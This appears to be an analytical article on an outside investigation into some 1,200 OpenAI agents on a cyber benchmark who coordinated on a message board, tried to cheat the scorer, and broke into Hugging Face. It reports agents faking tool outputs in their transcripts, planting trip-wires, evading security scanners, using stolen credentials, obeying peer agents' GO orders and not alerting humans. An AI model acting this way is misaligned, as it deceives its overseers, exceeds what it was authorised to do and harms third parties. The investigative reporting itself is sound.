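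Nothing enforced these orders. A HOLD worked only if the other agents read it in time and chose to comply, and a GO could push a reluctant agent to act. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no more right to approve the attack than it did.

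Any agent could also post under any name. At around 07:00 on July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under someone else's name and triggered an action. Soon afterwards, an agent called CDA23, which was coordinating much of the work that day, began to sign its messages cryptographically. In such a scheme, the sender keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. It uses the secret key to produce a signature for each message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message.

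At least 19 agents had published keys by the end of the day, and they had sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who that holder was. Some agents checked the signatures carefully, but at least one did not and ran a script because the instruction appeared to be signed.

### PHASEONE[big]

On the morning of July 9, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 found the board, which had begun about ten hours earlier. Wijk and his co-authors call this agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had them remove the second part of its handle to protect commercial information. The agent had a much larger budget left than PHASEONE10841 and asked for everything PHASEONE10841 had learned.

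PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, so it compressed its notes into a file and posted the file in pieces. PHASEONE[big] learned from the notes which leads other agents had already followed, and it referred to PHASEONE10841 in its reasoning as its predecessor. A separate message explained that the agents could compute their flags but thought the scorer was too strict to accept them. An agent normally starts with nothing from earlier runs, so the handover saved PHASEONE[big] a good deal of work.

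PHASEONE[big] had already seen the computed flag for its task. The agents called this being "poisoned", since they expected the scorer to find the flag in the transcript and fail them. It therefore wanted ways to hide the evidence and fake a proper solution. It set agents to work on replacing the target programs with easier ones, tampering with transcripts, and interfering with the grading process. By about 13:00 that day it had sent 31 assignments, and it went on to send hundreds. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others.

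While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. The share was closer to 20% on July 9 and had fallen to about 5% by July 11. These figures are rough because the investigators used different methods to count its assignments and the total. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found 9 that had received work from PHASEONE[big], either directly or through other agents. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

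PHASEONE[big] had a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200, but other agents sent about nine in ten of the assignments, and many were already working on the same projects when it arrived. It seems to have helped mainly by reducing duplication and keeping projects going that others had dropped.

### Experiments that could cost an agent its task

One of these projects concerned the scorer. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't normally learn what happens next. On July 9 an agent called 49903 realised that an agent could get round this by leaving behind a script that would post a message to the board when something read the flag. The others called this script a trip-wire. It might interfere with the scoring and cause the agent that left it to fail, and only the agents still running would benefit from the message.

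Wijk and his co-authors call this a self-risking experiment. Several agents tried it near the end of their budgets. Some set off false alarms by touching the flag themselves after setting the trip-wire, and had to apologise to the board. A few trip-wires worked, but the agents learned little from them except that something had read the flag. Agent 49903 prepared a more ambitious version for its own submission, but decided that what the others would learn didn't justify the risk to its task, and deleted the script minutes before submitting.

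PHASEONE[big] revived the idea after it had largely died out, and appointed a series of agents to recruit volunteers with little budget left. None of the attempts on July 10 seems to have produced a message from the scorer. Early on July 11 the recruiters found an agent called URI23816B, and a dozen or more others appear to have sent it suggestions, files and corrections. After URI23816B submitted, its trip-wire reported the beginning of the command that starts the scorer. This was a small result for so much work, but it was new information, and later agents used it to aim their own trip-wires better.

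Another group of agents wanted to know what would happen if a target program went down, hoping that Artifactory would then supply a modified version from its cache. An agent that took down its own target could not restore the original, so it would almost certainly fail if Artifactory did not supply the modified version. One agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

An agent called KAM1196A had promised to try the experiment. It wrote in its reasoning that the coordinator was counting on a sacrifice and that it should obey the collective. Later it tried to postpone the experiment for two hours. ARVO36861B, one of the agents urging it on, then asked it to "please honor commit", arguing that KAM1196A was already poisoned and so had no score to lose, while the result would help hundreds of others.

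KAM1196A considered this at some length, writing that its gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget but that continuity and fairness were reasons to go ahead. It decided to keep its promise because its own chances were already poor and the information could be valuable to many agents. The investigators pieced ARVO36861B's message together from two fragments and did not confirm that KAM1196A took its target down.

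ARVO36861B's argument depended on the mistaken belief that the scorer disqualified poisoned agents. KAM1196A could probably have passed by submitting the flag it had already seen, so it was giving up much more than either agent thought. The same mistake makes the volunteers look more generous than they were, because an agent that believes it has already failed thinks it has little to lose. EARLY[big], a volunteer with a very large budget left, worried about forfeiting its own chance of passing but concluded that this chance might already be close to zero.

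### Failed tests and wrong theories

Some experiments destroyed the agents that ran them. Early on July 9, an agent reported that its container had crashed and restarted, and that this seemed to have revived its target program. Other agents wanted to cause such a reset deliberately. One of them urged agent 53927, which had little budget left, to try a method that might crash it permanently. Agent 53927 announced the test and promised to report back, but its transcript ends right after the experiment. Within about ten minutes, the others had decided that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

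That evening an agent called off another dangerous test, of a way to alter tool outputs, because the volunteers had all gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the preceding five minutes, and no more than four had stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. This suggests that the test made them stop, though the investigators did not confirm it.

Agents also tried to predict the resets they did not cause. They first blamed a shortage of memory, until several agents reported resets when they had been using very little. On July 9 one agent announced that resets came at regular intervals and told the others to have their modified programs ready for the next one, but its prediction was wrong. Two large waves of resets then came unexpectedly around midnight at the start of July 11. Another agent assumed that the time between these waves was the normal interval,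 although a single interval is no evidence of a regular pattern. It persuaded others, including URI23816B, to hurry, but no resets came at the predicted time.

A more careful agent, NEWSIG, built a system that regularly posted a signal to the board, so other agents could tell from a missing signal when a reset had happened. It appears to have revealed one minor detail of how resets worked on July 12. The investigators found no case in which agents managed to trigger a reset on purpose.

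Agents also used the board as memory. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, so agents began to keep copies of their notes there. After one reset, an agent found messages it had written but could not remember sending.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The search for a way into Hugging Face also seems to have started with PHASEONE10841. On the morning of July 9 it found a dataset there with another model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The owner had to approve each request for access, so PHASEONE10841 asked the board for Hugging Face credentials. That same morning, agents got easier access to the internet by taking control of a sandbox that somebody else was renting from the cloud company Modal.

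At about 09:40 on July 10, an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them. For the rest of the day, agents tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets. They got approval for a few, but Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots.

The attack began at about 04:40 on July 11, when 38148c found that a specially prepared dataset could make a Hugging Face server return unrelated files. Another agent repeated this and posted the method. An agent working on the scorer then switched to Hugging Face, alerted the others and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Over the day, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

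At around 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. It became one of the main coordinators and, along with others, assigned agents to separate "lanes" of the attack. While preparing to copy data out, it asked the "swarm" to hold, and OpenAI reports that the other agents complied. By then, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack.

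About 700 agents took part, including those that only did preparatory work, such as searching for exposed credentials, and those that broke into servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. Agents that discovered the board during the attack joined in very quickly.

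By early July 12 the agents had obtained private database records and source code. OpenAI's technical report says that agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories during the intrusion. PHASEONE[big] also sent some assignments, but was not a main coordinator. It sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the ones that ran the ExploitGym targets, but they found none. PHASEONE[big] then seems to have stopped pursuing this, although its transcript ends soon afterwards, so its run may simply have finished.

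At around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board, including JAN183411, stopped running at the same time. All eleven agents that an analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol identified as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day. Wijk and his co-authors do not know why. The agents came from batches that had started at different times, and the investigators had not seen them discuss many budgets running out at once. An outside process therefore probably killed them, but it is unlikely that anyone at OpenAI did this to stop the attack, since the company did not yet know about it.

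Activity had already dropped sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. One of them assumed the errors meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the board that its token no longer worked. Agents also resumed attacking Artifactory that day and obtained administrator credentials for it.

### What the group achieved

Wijk and his co-authors think the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. The case is strongest for the trip-wires, because a lone agent would have had nobody to receive the message after it submitted. It is weaker for the other milestones. For example, agents built easier versions of many target programs and got them into Artifactory's cache, but one agent with enough time might have done that too. Nobody ran the same tasks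 without a message board for comparison, and the investigators say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

The agents never found a general way past the scorer they imagined. They did not manage to replace the real programs with modified ones, and OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems ran a substituted program. The plan may have had no chance of working, because the targets might never have come from that cache. The attack on Hugging Face also did not give them the information about the scorer that most of them wanted. Many of the agents that stopped on July 12 probably never submitted an answer, so they may have failed tasks for which they had known the correct flag for days.

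## How the agents tried to cheat, and what their reasoning shows

The agents could already compute their flags, but they expected a judge to reject those flags, not knowing that OpenAI was not running it. Much of what they did that week, including the attack on Hugging Face, followed from this mistake.

### The scorer the agents imagined

The benchmark generates flags with an HMAC, a standard formula that combines a secret key with some data so that nobody can predict the result without the key. Here the data described the task and the key still had its default value, so an agent could compute the flag itself.

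The agents had two reasons to think that this would not be enough. Their instructions warned against any other approach, and they had read the ExploitGym paper. The judge that Wang and colleagues describe in it rejects copies of known public exploits and exploits of the wrong vulnerability. A computed flag is a more blatant shortcut than either, since it involves no exploit.

The agents called this kind of scorer "causal" because it would check what had caused the agent to have the flag. They expected it to compare the submitted flag with the right answer and then have a model read the transcript. The model would probably look for where the flag first appeared and decide whether the specified vulnerability had produced it.

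OpenAI's scorer did not review transcripts, though it was sensible to read the paper as saying that it did. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations in lead-up to Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the scorer did not review them.

The mistake lasted because no agent still running could learn another agent's score. PHASEONE[big] hoped that one of the trip-wires would report a pass or a fail, but none that the investigators traced did. A single confirmed pass with a computed flag might have made most of the later work pointless.

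It is unclear how many agents passed this way without knowing it, because Wijk and his co-authors did not look closely at what agents submitted when their budgets ran out. An agent with an impossible task and no time left had nothing to lose by submitting the computed flag, so some probably did. Agent 49903, which deleted its trip-wire, seems to have reasoned this way, since it was more than 90% confident in the evidence for the computed flag.

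### What "poisoned" meant

A poisoned agent, one that had already seen its computed flag, expected the scorer to fail it even if it later captured the flag properly. The equivalent in the invoice example would be a scorer that fails any agent that has opened the answer file, even if the agent then makes an honest repair.

If that were true, a single look at the flag would do permanent damage. Agents therefore warned newcomers not to look, and many reminded themselves of this in their reasoning. One agent poisoned itself by accident when it searched for the exact flag and the system logged the search. It considered deleting some local files in case that helped, though it expected the scorer to see the original record anyway.

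The belief also removed a reason to work honestly. Some of the tasks that agents thought were impossible may only have been very hard, and an agent that kept trying might have solved one. But a poisoned agent thought that even a real solution would score zero, so its remaining options were to erase the evidence or use its budget to help others.

### Three ways to fool the scorer

Wijk and colleagues group PHASEONE[big]'s projects into three approaches and compare them on its two problems, faking a proper capture and hiding that it had already seen the flag:

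| Approach | Could it fake a legitimate capture? | Could it hide an earlier sight of the flag? | Progress by July 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the target with an easier program | Yes | No | Modified programs in Artifactory's cache, but no sign that any target loaded one |
| Alter the transcript or logs | Yes | Only by changing past entries | Faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, but no known change to past entries |
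| Tamper with the grading | Yes | Yes | The beginning of the command that starts the scorer |

Most of the activity on the board from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face began early on July 11 involved these approaches. The investigators could not say how agents divided their effort between altering records and tampering with the grading, because the model that sorted the messages often mislabeled one as the other.

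**Replacing the target.** This plan would have needed less lying than the others, because the agent would really have used the specified vulnerability to capture the flag, but in a program that other agents had quietly made easier to break. Wijk and his co-authors scored messages by how much they changed what their readers did next. An agent posted the highest-scoring message, the first package of code for putting chosen programs into the cache, at about 17:00 on July 9. The administrator credentials that agents obtained on July 13 would probably have made this step easy.

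Agents made more progress at **altering their own transcripts**. On the afternoon of July 9, an agent called GSTX[big] showed that it could add invented text in front of a tool's real output, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had tampered with their transcripts. Around 02:00 on July 11, another agent found a way to suppress the real output as well. About six and a half hours later, an agent called DAVJUL7 made its transcript show one command while a different one ran. It published the method an hour later, and within another half hour KAM1196A had found a different way to do much the same thing.

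In one test, the transcript shows a command that should print REAL, followed by the output SPOOFTEST. The other successful cases the investigators found were also small and obvious. They found faked tool calls in about 7% of their transcripts and expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their search missed some cases they already knew about.

Many more agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts than managed to do it. At least 20% wrote clearly about it, and an earlier count with looser criteria came to about half. PHASEONE[big] showed particular interest. More than 15% of the assignments it sent were about transcripts, which is about 30 if SC Magazine UK is right that it sent 196 in all.

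DUPB, an agent that was not poisoned, asked GSTX[big] whether the trick could fake a flag capture. GSTX[big] said it could but advised DUPB not to try yet, because a failed attempt might show DUPB the flag and poison it. The investigators had no time to look for an exact plan. One of the AI agents that read transcripts for them reported that many of the agents involved were unsure whether it would work.

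None of these techniques could change what was already in the transcript. Agents often edited log files inside their own containers, but these were separate from the transcripts the investigators read. The agents usually suspected this. One agent that considered deleting the record of its first sight of the flag asked itself whether this would be ethical and noted that someone could probably detect the edit.

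Another flaw in the plan was that the agents wanted to falsify their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript would probably read both. Wijk and his co-authors searched all their transcripts for attempts to fool the scorer by manipulating the chain of thought and found none. So even if an agent had faked an exploit perfectly, the transcript would still have contained its plan to fake it.

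The investigators are not sure why agents overlooked this. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the models may have learned that scorers don't check reasoning. The agents may also have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper or from what they knew of similar scorers. The oversight helped the investigators, who learned much of what they know about the cheating from the agents' reasoning.

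**Tampering with the grading** could in principle have solved both of PHASEONE[big]'s problems, but agents made less progress on it than on any other approach. Some hoped to get their own code into the scorer, but they learned too little from the trip-wires about how the scorer ran. EARLY[big] made a last, more ambitious attempt, but the investigators discovered it too late to find out how it ended.

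### Why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face

Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says the attack grew out of this effort to trick the scorer. Agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked. Some also thought that part of the scorer, or the target programs, might run on Hugging Face's servers.

To check this, the investigators took the 100 agents that joined between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on July 11, the peak hour for joining. They had AI agents read the transcripts and tag each reason that an agent gave:

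| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

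These counts are weak evidence of which motive mattered more, because the average agent has between three and four tags and at least 86 of the 100 must have both of the two most common tags. When an analysis agent picked one main motive for each agent, it chose information about the scorer for around 60% and solutions or other agents' transcripts for roughly 30%.

A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but it could come from bad labels. Wijk and colleagues warn that they had no time to inspect the labels in detail and that there may be errors. They also think the two leading motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent that wanted to read another agent's transcript might have hoped to copy an exploit from it or to find out how the scorer had treated it.

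OpenAI describes the motive differently in its technical report, saying the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Something similar had happened during training in May, when an agent missing a file for its task guessed that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and searched for the file there, using a token somebody had exposed online.

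The agents' situation in July is better evidence than the tags that they wanted a way past the scorer. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no proper solution to steal, and they already knew how to compute their flags. They thought they still needed a way past the scorer. But 89 of 100 agents were also tagged as looking for solutions or transcripts, so OpenAI's description is incomplete rather than wrong.

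Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. JAN183411, the first to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server, knew that another agent had already searched one relevant dataset and found nothing. It reasoned that the logs of earlier agents might contain something new even if those agents had all failed, and that it had plenty of budget left. Agents that joined at the peak hour had a working method to copy, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that discovered the method.

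The 21 for helping peers covers only the reasons agents gave for joining an attack, so it can be low even though agents freely shared what they found. Wijk and his co-authors noticed no agents that tried to benefit from others' work without contributing, and many agents took up a job on the board with little thought about whether it would help their own task. One agent that did consider this wrote that keeping a vulnerability to itself might be unfair to others with deadlines, but also that the board was risky because nothing in its task told agents to help one another.

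### What agents wrote about limits

The agents were wrong about the scorer, but they understood that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found strong evidence that agents often described their own or others' actions as unintended. They saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued anyway, citing its impossible task and "peers doing it".

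One agent worked out that another agent was probably behind a Hugging Face account that had uploaded malicious datasets. It judged this to be malicious activity and declined to join. A different agent found a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. It left the machines alone because of the ethical risk, but went on using stolen Hugging Face credentials.

The agent that asked the board about emailing a dataset's owner had found email credentials in the Modal sandbox that agents had taken over. It worried that writing to a real researcher could look like social engineering, or manipulating a person into giving access. The agent that vetoed the email agreed, and advised getting data only through Hugging Face directly. The first agent's reasoning names the objector as 38148C. The agent that opposed emailing a Hugging Face user therefore appears to be the same one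 that posted the stolen Hugging Face credentials and found the first working attack on the company's servers.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. They give no count of refusals, but more than 90% of the 533 established agents took part in the attack, so at most about 50 stayed out. Some of those may have been busy with other work or near the end of their budgets. An agent could also have held back without writing down why, and the searches would probably have missed it.

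Agents could also drop their objections under pressure. One stopped because the attack was unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted GO. Still, the written objections make it hard to argue that the agents simply misunderstood the rules.

### Nobody told a human

The investigators separately searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert a person to the hacking or cheating, or considered doing so. Only three to six of the ten hits were real, which is less than 0.5% of the transcripts. In each of these, the agent considered alerting someone but did not. The search may have missed some cases, but even if it missed three out of four, the share would be below 2%.

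These agents gave weak reasons for not reporting what they found. One found exposed credentials, wondered whether to report them, and decided this was not its task. Another recognised a massive security breach at Hugging Face and thought about notifying someone, but noted there was no user to tell. It decided only to avoid using the secrets it had found. A third became confident that agents were using somebody's data without permission, but said it could not report this externally.

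None of the agents looked for a way to report a problem, although they had internet access and were in contact with Hugging Face's systems. At least one had found working email credentials when it wanted to ask for data, though using them to send a warning would also have been unauthorised. OpenAI does not seem to have given the agents an obvious channel for raising problems, and an agent in an automated test has no user waiting for its reply.

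Some agents reported their concerns on the message board, as if it had the authority to deal with them. One saw a private key in some logs and called on the board for urgent containment. The security problem was real, but the agent was reporting it to other agents, one of which had presumably caused it.

### Hiding from the scorer, from security systems and from people

The evidence that agents tried to deceive the automated scorer is very strong. The agents wrote about it openly, worked on it for days and altered real transcripts. One agent considered writing a false log that showed only a proper exploit, hoping the scorer would prefer it to the real one. Every time the investigators saw an agent explain why it wanted to alter its transcript, its aim was to fool the scorer.

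Agents also tried to get past automated security at both companies. When a scanner rejected files that contained a stolen database token, an agent decided to disguise the token. Another agent, whose connections to Hugging Face were blocked, looked for connections that would seem more ordinary. Others reasoned about faking the routine checks that OpenAI's systems run on containers.

Wijk and his co-authors had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. It reported that this kind of reasoning was very frequent, but they give no count. Their examples come from a search of about 285 transcripts, because they didn't have time to study most of the results from the full set. In those examples, agents dealt with whatever blocked their next step and made no wider attempt to cover their tracks. Wijk and his co-authors are not confident that their search would have caught a more sophisticated attempt.

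The evidence that agents hid their actions from people is much weaker. The clearest cases involved Hugging Face. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private code repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics that nobody should merge. Another added a malicious configuration file and called it a metadata test. Such descriptions are mainly for people to read, so they are hard to see as anything but deception. A third agent had several stolen accounts and used the one that looked most established to request access to a dataset, because that request was more likely to succeed.

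Other examples are ambiguous. One agent considered not posting a method on the board until it had read the files it wanted, partly to avoid a "service patch". It may have feared that people would notice the hole and close it. Another wanted to load some code in a "less suspicious" way, but it may have been thinking only of an automatic filter.

OpenAI's researchers were running their own monitors for severe deception in the transcripts and told the investigators that they had found nothing notable so far. That work was unfinished, and both searches could have missed a few serious cases.

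The agents rarely tried to deceive people, but this is not very reassuring. As far as they could tell, nobody was watching them, so they had little reason to hide anything from a supervisor. These transcripts contain little evidence of how they would have answered a person who asked what they were doing.

A false transcript also misleads anyone who reads it, whether or not the agent had a human reader in mind. The ExploitGym paper gave the agents some reason to expect a human reader. Wang and colleagues had two AI judges score most of their successful runs and sent the 19 cases out of 313 where the judges disagreed to human reviewers.

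## How investigators get access, and on what terms

Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI let them. Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents did to its servers, but OpenAI held nearly all the evidence of why they did it. OpenAI's terms therefore limited which questions the investigators could answer and what they could publish.

### Three visits to OpenAI

After disclosing its role on July 21, OpenAI announced that it would work with METR on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On July 28, METR published its own proposal for investigating such incidents, according to its *Updates*. The next day OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood, and the investigators started work that evening.

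The plan was a single two-day visit on July 30 and 31. OpenAI first provided about 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. The investigators asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million board entries, which arrived late on the last day. The investigators finished a draft off site on August 1, with a warning that they could not draw confident conclusions from what they had seen.

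On August 3 the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen all the relevant activity. They offered to go ahead without it if they could state clearly what was missing. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need a lot more time to put the data together, and invited them back for August 5 and 6 to ask how it had chosen the existing transcripts. The investigators' second draft warned that they might still be missing most of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated their check on a larger sample, found that they had roughly 30% of that activity, and invited them a third time.

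For the visit of August 15 and 16, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts found with a simple search similar to one the investigators had proposed. These covered nearly all the activity on the board, and the investigators again revised their report heavily. They submitted it on August 19, received OpenAI's comments and redactions the following night, and published it on August 26. OpenAI published its own report the same day, without first showing it to the investigators.

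OpenAI deserves some credit for not stopping after the first or second visit, which would have left the public with a report based on less than a third of the relevant activity. But this also means the quality of the investigation depended on OpenAI's voluntary decision to continue.

### The seven questions and what they left out

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, which in shortened form were:

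1. Which models took part in the attack? Did OpenAI use them internally or only test them, and did it intend all of them for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did this change during the incident?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate agents collaborate to a significant extent, and how?
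7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions are close to ones in METR's own proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The question is reasonable, given how many of the tasks were impossible, but answering "yes" also moves some of the blame from OpenAI's models to a benchmark that other people designed.

METR's proposal also covered whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The agreement left out all three, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

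Because training was out of scope, the investigators could not pursue at least one promising lead. An OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many agents accepted assignments from strangers on the board. The investigators also could not assess whether OpenAI's cyber classifiers would have prevented the attack, and say only that the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

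OpenAI also set the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13. It chose June 26 because a model gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and July 13 because the agents made their final meaningful attack on Hugging Face that day. Nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI replaced Artifactory and wiped the earlier messages. Forlini gives the period as July 7 to 13, which covers nearly all the data but not the full period agreed.

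These dates excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the week after July 13, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The second gap may be more serious. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had managed to alter past entries in its transcript by July 13, but they cannot rule out that some agents succeeded after gaining this deeper access.

### What the investigators could use

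OpenAI paid no fee, but it gave the investigators free API credits for its models. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read and classify transcripts. METR could probably have afforded this itself, since it says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August.

The speed would have been harder to buy. OpenAI normally limits how much text a customer can process per minute. It started the investigators at 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, one pass through all 1,300 would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. The investigators made twelve such passes, which would take more than 32 hours at the first limit and a little over 3 at the last.

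OpenAI also had to switch off the cyber classifiers for the investigators, because the classifiers initially interfered with the analysis. Even a well-funded outsider could not have arranged this without an agreement with OpenAI.

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming. They asked for the researchers' impressions of the agents and for details of how OpenAI had compiled the data. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they could request data but not look for it themselves.

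The investigators also could not run the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out some simple experiments, such as giving the model the same impossible task with a clear way to report problems and seeing whether it still cheated.

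The investigators could not read the transcripts off site, which caused smaller problems. They added some anecdotes to the report while off site and could not check them. In one case, they lost track of which agent had written a piece of reasoning about trip-wires.

OpenAI had some reason to be careful with outsiders, because they could lose its secrets. On August 31, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

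### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

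A paraphrase is weaker evidence than a quotation, especially of what an agent understood. These models often reason in clipped, odd phrases, so anyone paraphrasing them has to decide what the phrases mean. The investigators marked the parts they were unsure about with a second kind of bracket.

OpenAI also removed details of the agents' budgets, how container resets worked, and how it had trained and used the internal research model. As a check on the redactions, the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text explicitly says so. If OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe the gap, the statement would have had to disclose that too.

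This protection is useful because a company cannot delete a major finding unless the authors either disclose the deletion or go along with it. But readers have to trust the authors about what counts as important. The statement also covers only what OpenAI removed from the report, not limits on what the investigators could look at.

Wijk and colleagues also revised structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments. Unlike marked redactions, changes such as softening a paragraph are invisible to readers.

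### Disputes about independence

Some readers who discussed the report online objected to calling it independent, because OpenAI had chosen the dates, narrowed the questions and kept the right to redact, and could then take credit for inviting outsiders in. In November, OpenAI did cite the investigation as part of "years of work with third party evaluators", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

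The objection is correct that OpenAI controlled the scope, but there is less evidence that it used this control to suppress embarrassing findings. The published report says that more than 90% of the established agents on the board joined an attack, that agents tampered with their transcripts, and that almost none considered telling a human. It also gives a different main motive for the attack than OpenAI had. If OpenAI had wanted to remove awkward material, it would probably have started with these findings. The terms did more to protect OpenAI from criticism of its safeguards and its response, which the investigators had agreed not to assess.

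Critics also argued that OpenAI could refuse to work with METR and Redwood again if it disliked what they wrote. The investigators largely concede this. They write that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected judgement calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims.

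The investigators are unusually open about the pressure on their judgement calls, but they don't say which calls they mean, so readers can't correct for it. The pressure seems more likely to have affected the tone than the counts of messages and agents, which OpenAI could easily check. Their praise for OpenAI, including the remark that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", therefore deserves more caution than their numbers.

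The best argument for accepting such terms is that without them there would probably have been no outside report, or only a much later one. The investigators got access eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role, and published four weeks after that. Without their report, the public would know far less about what the agents wrote. Forlini notes that OpenAI's technical report left out even the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August.

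That was a good reason for METR and Redwood to agree, but it does not justify every restriction. OpenAI could have provided the same transcripts while letting the investigators assess its safeguards, or limited its redactions to a few categories agreed in advance. Anthropic accepted that kind of limit on redactions in October.

### METR's proposal for a full investigation

METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It says independent researchers should ideally lead these investigations, and at minimum review them thoroughly.

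The first group of questions covers what happened, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents would have gone further under different conditions. This group is close to what OpenAI agreed to in July. The second group covers causes, such as whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the causes.

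Questions about causes need much deeper access. The investigation of July and August provided some of what METR had proposed:

| Access in METR's proposal | Access at OpenAI in July and August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the internal research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Nearly complete transcripts by the third visit |
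| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data with AI classifiers | No, because training was out of scope |
| Ablation tests, for an even more thorough investigation | No, for the same reason |

An ablation test removes part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. For example, OpenAI could train a version of the model without the exercises in which agents collaborate, and check whether it still takes orders from strangers on a message board. The result would be far better evidence of a cause than anything in a transcript, but retraining a large model is expensive, and only the company can do it.

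METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and accepts that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI is of the narrower kind. Doing that kind first makes sense as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for the full investigation.

### Other ways to get access

Outsiders can also get inside a company before anything has gone wrong, or with a government behind them. The main differences are in who starts the process and who has the last word on publication:

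| Route | Who starts it | Who controls the data | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR's proposed full investigation | The company, after a serious incident | The company, which gives investigators broad access | Researchers would share findings with the public and other parties |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, spring 2026 | METR and the companies that take part | The companies | METR, after each company approves the use of its non-public information |
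| METR staff at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, which gives METR access close to an employee's | METR, with redactions only in narrow categories |
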